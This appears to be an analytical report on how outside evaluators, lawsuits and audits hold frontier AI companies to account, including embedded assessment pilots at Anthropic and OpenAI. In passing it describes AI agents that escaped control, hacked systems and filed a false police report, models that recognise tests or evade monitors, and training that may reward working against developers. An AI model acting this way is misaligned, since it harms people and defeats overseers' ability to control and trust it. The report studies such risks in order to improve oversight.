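The way a scorecard combines its marks can change which company ranks first. Suppose one maker of appointment software gets 9 out of 10 for transparency and 3 for testing, while a rival gets 4 and 7. If the two marks count equally, the first company has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If testing counts double, the rival leads by 6 to 5. Neither weighting is wrong, so a reader choosing between the two products should look at the separate marks before the overall grade.

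A more basic objection is that these indicators mostly measure what companies disclose and commit to, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy without making any model safer. The institute's own campaigning gives companies another reason to dismiss a bad grade, although readers can judge the published evidence for themselves. Some of the companies' answers are more useful than the grades. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it had the final say over what appeared in its own safety reports.

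### Filing complaints and suing

A watchdog can file a formal complaint to give its evidence to someone with legal powers. AI Forensics sent its findings from about 2,000 Grok conversations, including deepfakes of politicians and sexual images of people who might be minors, to French regulators and to Point de Contact. EU law requires platforms to give priority to Point de Contact's reports of illegal content. Regulators can demand the internal records needed to prove a complaint.

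A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents and its employees to answer questions under oath, if the case lasts long enough. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which carries the first plaintiff's name, argues that the companies "must be stopped" because they cannot reliably control what they build.

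Some of the evidence concerns AI agents that acted without human control. One tried to hack a university's digital library, another got into an Australian government health database, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

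Those warnings will make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen serious harm. They are weaker evidence of illegal conduct, because predicting a disaster is not against the law and a frank company shouldn't be worse off in court than a silent one. The incidents are better evidence, but the plaintiffs will have to show what each defendant itself did. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the worst harm they fear hasn't happened yet.

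The state does not have to show that. Three days later, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a separate suit against OpenAI. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, and focuses on the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. This narrower case looks easier to win, because a judge can decide from logs and emails whether OpenAI missed warnings, but may well think legislators should decide whether five companies can keep building frontier AI.

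People who say they were personally harmed have a more direct claim. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that several plaintiffs were suing over naked images they say Grok made from photos of them as children. xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate, and in July the company sued a user over such material, according to Masnick and Bode of the technology site Techdirt.

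### Legal obstacles and safe harbours

Many companies' terms of service forbid automated data collection and attempts to get round safeguards, both of which a watchdog's testing may involve. A company can close the researcher's account, often with little explanation, or go to court. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, claiming that it had broken the law when it collected data showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, though an appeal was still pending in January 2026. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop a small organisation, as AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study showed, because even a successful defence costs money. X later blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-generated sexual images, according to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*. Critics of AI companies have also faced subpoenas (Fortune, 2025) and US government sanctions (Klasfeld,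 *Saturday Rewind*, 2026).

A *safe harbour* would protect researchers who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers voluntarily commit not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts for doing the work. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) added standard reports for flaws and a shared way to pass them on, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice, so that nobody can use the protection as an excuse for causing harm.

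Deciding who qualifies is the difficult part. If the company decides, it can refuse critics it dislikes. An independent body could apply published rules instead, and could review account bans after the fact. Even then, a company can waive only its own claims, so researchers could still be prosecuted. That risk matters for anyone who wants to test whether a model will produce sexual images of children, since making or possessing such images is a crime in most countries. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had to design its study to avoid viewing illegal material.

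In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide access to public data. But the Act was written for platforms, and when AI Forensics examined it in January 2026, it covered X but not Grok's separate app and website. Researchers could therefore use it to ask about pictures that Grok had posted publicly, but not about the more explicit ones that people were making in private.

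## Working inside a company as an outside evaluator

Outside evaluators have to guess much less when a company lets them work inside it. The company also decides how long they stay, which records they can see and what they may publish. An evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic can learn far more than AI Forensics could learn about Grok, but has less freedom to discuss the findings.

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got a nearly finished model and a short deadline. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 through a programming interface before Anthropic released it. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

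Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors all of that use. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

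METR had been moving in this direction for a year. In November 2025, it planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into regular public reports on the industry (METR, 2025). It would use evidence of models' real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, and information requested from the companies. The Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, which covered four developers, was the pilot. But evaluators can only request information that they know exists, a problem that embedding them in the company is supposed to solve.

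### The two arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic (quoted in Gyges). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how Anthropic trains them. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported that they could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

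Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. The pilot that OpenAI announced two months later gives each of its four assessors a separate subject and separate terms. The two companies' arrangements differ at nearly every step:

| Step | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, models and their training | An agreed subject for each assessor |
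| Time | Ongoing | Fixed periods for some, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends |
| Models and records | Almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and training records |
| Interviews | About 15 in METR's November assessment | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
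| Redaction | Certain sensitive information; in the November assessment, any non-public information | Confidential and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Only Anthropic's arrangement has produced a substantial report so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced its October terms, so the report is an imperfect test of those terms. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were not due to begin until early December.

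### Agreeing on the scope

METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. The faster a developer's models improve, the less time it has to find out what is wrong with each one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets a threshold for this speedup, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it if its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the likely cause is AI doing research rather than, say, more computing power.

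This was a good question to give an outsider because most of the evidence was in Anthropic's records and the company had already published its own answer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the wording, since it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

OpenAI's outside assessors are to examine whether its models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice if they didn't. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for three of them. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it if it did. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may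 have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but choosing the largest makes it harder to accuse the company of picking an easy one. METR sets its own priorities within the run.

Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models. It plans to publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is probably only a partly independent check on OpenAI.

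None of the four is responsible for finding out how OpenAI's leaders decide on a release. An assessor could establish that a monitor misses things without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had warned about it and been overruled. This is a serious gap because people outside OpenAI know so little about who ordered the slowdown in August. Amodei's pledge is broader on this point because it covers adherence to safety practices and commitments, though METR's November assessment did not need to examine them.

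### Staff and equipment

METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That was enough time to answer one well-defined question, but not to audit a company of thousands of people.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some vetting is unavoidable when evaluators will see trade secrets, but a company could keep out a known critic by citing security concerns. An evaluator can discourage this by publishing how many people the company rejected, even if it cannot name them.

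Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules are easier to enforce than rules about friendships with company staff would be.

Having evaluators work on the company's own machines protects its secrets, which matters because evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its access keys for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company could reasonably hesitate to send its training records to an organisation of METR's size, but it has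 a much weaker reason to refuse to show them to METR's staff in its own office.

### Access to models and records

At Anthropic, METR reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, and surveys of employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves. For most of this assessment, then, METR had less access than the term "employee-like" suggests.

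METR still found things that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

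Anthropic's public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the company was well below its threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, which is a good reason to let evaluators see a company's internal reports as well as its data.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests, that the model could not do the research in question.

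OpenAI's assessors get narrower but still unusual access. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read their raw reasoning. It can also read selected alignment tests, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. Its staff can ask for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests, showing which ones OpenAI approved or declined, and explain how that affected its conclusions.

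The list is a clever protection because it makes a refusal public, but it works only for records that the evaluator has heard of. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An assessor who could read it could learn of a worrying test and ask for the results. But Slack also contains a lot of gossip and private information, so a company has legitimate reasons to keep outsiders out. A search tool limited to channels about safety and training might be an acceptable compromise.

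### Talking to employees

METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. A year earlier, it had reviewed an Anthropic risk report using a similar mix of internal documents, written answers and conversations with key employees. Interviews help an evaluator interpret the documents and, as Von Arx put it, find her own blind spots.

OpenAI controls these conversations more tightly. It approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this *attestation*) or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

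Suppose the clinic software company from the earlier examples invited an evaluator in on these terms. Over lunch, the engineer who moved to billing tells her that nobody has measured waiting times since the double-booking feature launched. If the company confirms this, she can publish it. If not, she could check the records, and finding no waiting times there would probably be proof enough. But if he tells her that a manager asked him not to measure them, there may be no record of that request. If the company wouldn't confirm it either, she could report only that the company had declined to confirm something an employee said.

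Attestation has some merit because employees can be wrong or repeat rumours, and a formal answer gives the public something to hold the company to later. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. For allegations of misconduct, though, the procedure gives the accused too much control, and an employee has to assume that the company will find out who talked. Evaluators need at least one confidential route for such information. At OpenAI, the natural recipient would be the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can already contact directly if it cannot resolve a dispute with the company's executives.

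### Analysing the evidence and drafting the report

METR's estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

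The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate of improvement. When it included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been misleadingly low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

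METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but described that figure as very uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, on a simple reading AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

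All of this applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear answers. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader. Messier work may have sped up less, and benchmarks with clear answers cannot show whether it did.

A company usually sees a draft before publication, which gives it a chance to correct errors but also to soften criticism. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to their wording after feedback from Anthropic. For the February risk report, METR wrote one review of the report as first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, then published both with an appendix on the differences. This was more useful because readers could see what Anthropic had got wrong before METR intervened and judge the effect of the review. Any evaluator could do the same without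 new access or extra money.

### Redacting the evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR disclosed this and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

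Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason than embarrassment, since publishing how a company doubled its rate of progress, for example, might speed up the race that METR was warning about. But the same reason could justify withholding almost anything interesting in an assessment of research speed, and withholding it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest.

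Outsiders could not tell how much each motive contributed. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. When METR reviewed the February report, it said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public information. Evaluators may be the only outsiders able to judge such omissions, so it would make sense to add this to their job.

METR warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers who could not see it therefore had to trust the judgement of the few people who had. In September, Cotra had written that the field could not develop safety standards if everyone had to rely on "opaque judgment" (Cotra). Two months later, she relied on some herself when she argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Her colleagues at METR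 wrote the report, but she had not read the unredacted version.

The British Parliament did not get the full report either. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

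That is an unusually frank admission, and Anthropic deserves some credit for agreeing with a report that was awkward for it. But its agreement doesn't verify the report. Anthropic might accept a wrong conclusion because the figure makes it look good shortly before it sells shares, or because it supports Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. The company could let a few people outside METR read the full version under confidentiality agreements. The UK AI Security Institute, which already tests Anthropic's models, is an obvious candidate and could tell Byrne's committee whether the public conclusions follow from the evidence.

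OpenAI's terms are better in this respect. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Mowshowitz quotes a statement from Apollo Research that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. The committee can at least compare the published findings with the complete ones, but it belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent and has not promised to publish the comparison.

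A worse term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released ones. The main argument for putting evaluators inside companies was that the most dangerous period may come before release. METR's assessment of Anthropic left out most of the evidence, but it at least gave the public a conclusion about unreleased models. Transluce may be able to show more of its evidence, but only about models that outsiders can already partly test.

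### Publishing the findings

The right to publish without a veto can lose much of its value if the company can delay publication. OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which give the company time to deal with a problem before the public hears about it. This protects the public as well as the company when a report describes a security flaw, but a month's delay could make a report about a decision to release a model useless. An agreement should limit how long the company can delay publication, and should let the evaluator announce that a report exists.

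Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes "meta-transparency", an evaluator's right to explain publicly what it could not see or do. Apollo Research plans two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These commitments make it difficult for a company to present a restricted assessment as showing that nothing is wrong, although readers still won't have the missing evidence.

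NPR reported that METR's November assessment had raised concern about AI building more powerful AI without human help, and that some people were calling for new regulation of the practice. Mowshowitz wrote that it had led many people to expect rapid progress sooner. Partly because of METR's reputation, the assessment changed people's minds even though it left out most of its best evidence. If a later METR report turned out to be badly wrong, readers would find it much harder to decide how much to trust the next one.

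### AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, can be used to compare these arrangements by how much an auditor must take on trust. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more non-public information and see the company's practices as a whole, so they can check more of its statements. At level 3, they would have still deeper access and follow the company over time. Level 4 is meant to be reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive its auditors, which is roughly the standard rival countries would want before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues proposed level 1 as the starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

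These levels were defined before either company had embedded evaluators, so what follows is inference. METR's November assessment plausibly reached the top of level 1. It drew on company-wide data and interviews, but it covered only one question and METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely. The October terms could support a level 2 assessment if METR uses them to test whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices.

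The work of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at OpenAI looks like level 1, since each group's work covers a limited subject and OpenAI decides on access. Apollo Research probably comes closest to level 2 because it will follow the same question through training, testing and internal use. Goodfire's work doesn't fit the scale well because it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Nobody is near level 4. An evaluator who works on a company's computers and reads the records it provides may catch a careless omission but would have little chance of detecting a well-planned deception.

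The levels describe how confident the auditor can be, but the public may be much less confident. A future METR assessment could reach level 2 inside Anthropic while the public sees only a two-page summary and a list of redactions. Anyone who cites a level should also say how much of the evidence other experts can check.

### Criticisms of embedding

The simplest complaint is that OpenAI promised more than it delivered. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", and Transluce says its terms are not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.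 Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

Ahmad described the pilot fairly but did not address the promise of employee-like access. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving a date for that access or admitting that it no longer intends to provide it. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not agreed on the details.

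Either company can also end its arrangement. Gyges raised this objection to Anthropic's plan in September, a month before the company announced METR's new access. Expelling METR would be embarrassing, but Anthropic could renew the agreement with a narrower scope, and few people would notice. It would help if the contract set a minimum term, required public notice of any change in access, and let the evaluator publish a final report after the company ends the arrangement.

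There are also very few evaluators. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, compared with thousands at Anthropic. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect assessments of both. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August, which should let it hire, but frontier companies often want to employ the people best able to judge their research. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests.

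Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic socially. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to as well by that standard. The comparison is reasonable, although far more people are qualified to replace an accountant than to replace METR. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, so it doesn't simply protect its friends. But social ties could still influence which questions it chooses or how quickly it accepts an explanation, and published disagreements would not reveal that. The best protection is probably a second evaluator with different connections who examines some of the same evidence, which is one reason OpenAI's four assessors should overlap more in what they examine.

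### Duties to use outside evaluators

Most of this activity is voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge could cover anything from an arrangement like METR's, which has desks at Anthropic, to a much lighter engagement. Anthropic also uses the health security nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true even though the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

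The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them, alongside the company's own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. With so few evaluators available, a company might use the second exception quite often. The Code also concerns tests of models, so a signatory could comply without letting evaluators work in its offices, use its internal Slack or interview its staff.

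American state laws vary more. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. California's newer system of designated verifiers is also optional. Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028, which gives evaluators a claim to access that a company cannot withdraw. By then METR, Transluce and Apollo Research will have had more than a year to learn what kinds of access auditors need, and Illinois would do well to ask them before it decides what counts as an audit.

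## Paying for scrutiny without buying the result

The audited company is the obvious candidate to pay for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028, because it has the money and most industries already work this way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the researchers knew of no audit market in which anyone but the audited party hired the auditor. Their experiment in India offers the best evidence of how this *auditee pays* arrangement affects auditors' findings and how to improve them.

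### How money affects a judgement

Suppose the clinic software company wants an outside audit of its double-booking feature and asks three firms how they would do it. Two propose comparing waiting times in rich and poor postcodes. The third proposes checking how accurately the software predicts missed appointments. The company hires the third firm because its plan is cheaper, and the firm honestly reports that the predictions are accurate. The company's choice of auditor has kept the awkward finding about waiting times out of the report, perhaps unintentionally.

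A year later the contract is up for renewal. The auditor has since noticed the waiting times, but they are outside her brief and she knows the company would not like reading about them. She mentions them informally to the product manager and leaves them out of the report, although nobody asked her to omit them. She likes the product team, and a former colleague of hers has just taken a well-paid job there.

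It is hard to catch an assessor favouring whoever pays it, but researchers can compare assessors paid by different parties. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Industry money in universities

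Many academics have taken the industry's money too, though they may seem more independent than hired auditors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined computer science faculty at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto, using published CVs and websites to find ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 academics whose funding it could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58%) had received such funding. That number rises to 32 (97%) when doctoral funding and past jobs are also counted.

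The 97% figure counts an old internship the same as a current grant and leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties were unknown. If none of those 16 had any ties, the figure would be 65%. The ethics researchers were not unusual in taking grants, since 58% of all AI faculty with known funding had also done so. The data stop in April 2020 and cover four elite departments, so they are weak evidence about academics elsewhere or today.

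The study also measured ties rather than their effect on research. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can influence academics even when companies don't intend it to, because people who need grants have a reason to choose questions that funders like. They do not claim that the companies set out to influence academics. They compare the companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science. Most of that money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, though much of the work was good science.

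Technology companies accept the general point when it suits them. Google once questioned a campaign group's research on the grounds that Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded the group.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

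Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest as they were. The new system had four parts:

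- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

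Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

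The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants account for part of the average difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

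The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases.

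The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and changed nothing. They estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

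### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors had much the same incentives as an AI evaluator whose client can choose someone else next year. Rules against cheating had not been enough, but the same audit firms reported more truthfully once the plants could no longer choose or pay them. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on an evaluator's good character, but it also offers some hope, because the remedy was mostly administrative.

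Backchecks might be easier for some AI tests than for river pollution, because a river changes from week to week, while a company can store a model and let a second evaluator run the same test on the same version. If METR reports how often a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, Apollo Research could repeat a random fifth of the trials. Backchecks would work badly for questions without a settled method, such as whether a model might undermine human control, because two honest evaluators could disagree without either making a mistake.

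Random assignment needs a supply of competent assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. But the evaluator would then get to know the company's staff better, which makes an independent second check more useful.

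The biggest difference between Gujarat and AI may be the regulator's power. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants most likely to face that penalty were the ones that reduced their pollution. An AI company that receives a bad report often faces only embarrassment. Changing who pays evaluators could therefore make them more truthful without making models any safer.

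### The company pays: Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

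Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company will fund the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pool or from government.

Accenture's wider AI business is probably a greater threat to its independence than the fee. Its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so it could survive losing this contract, but it also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, including Anthropic's. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group built around Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its colleagues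 at Accenture would have to explain to clients why they had recommended it.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall a well-known precedent from accounting, in which the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done anything similar. Still, a month after announcing the partnership, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Accenture as a whole may meet that standard, but its Claude business looks much less independent.

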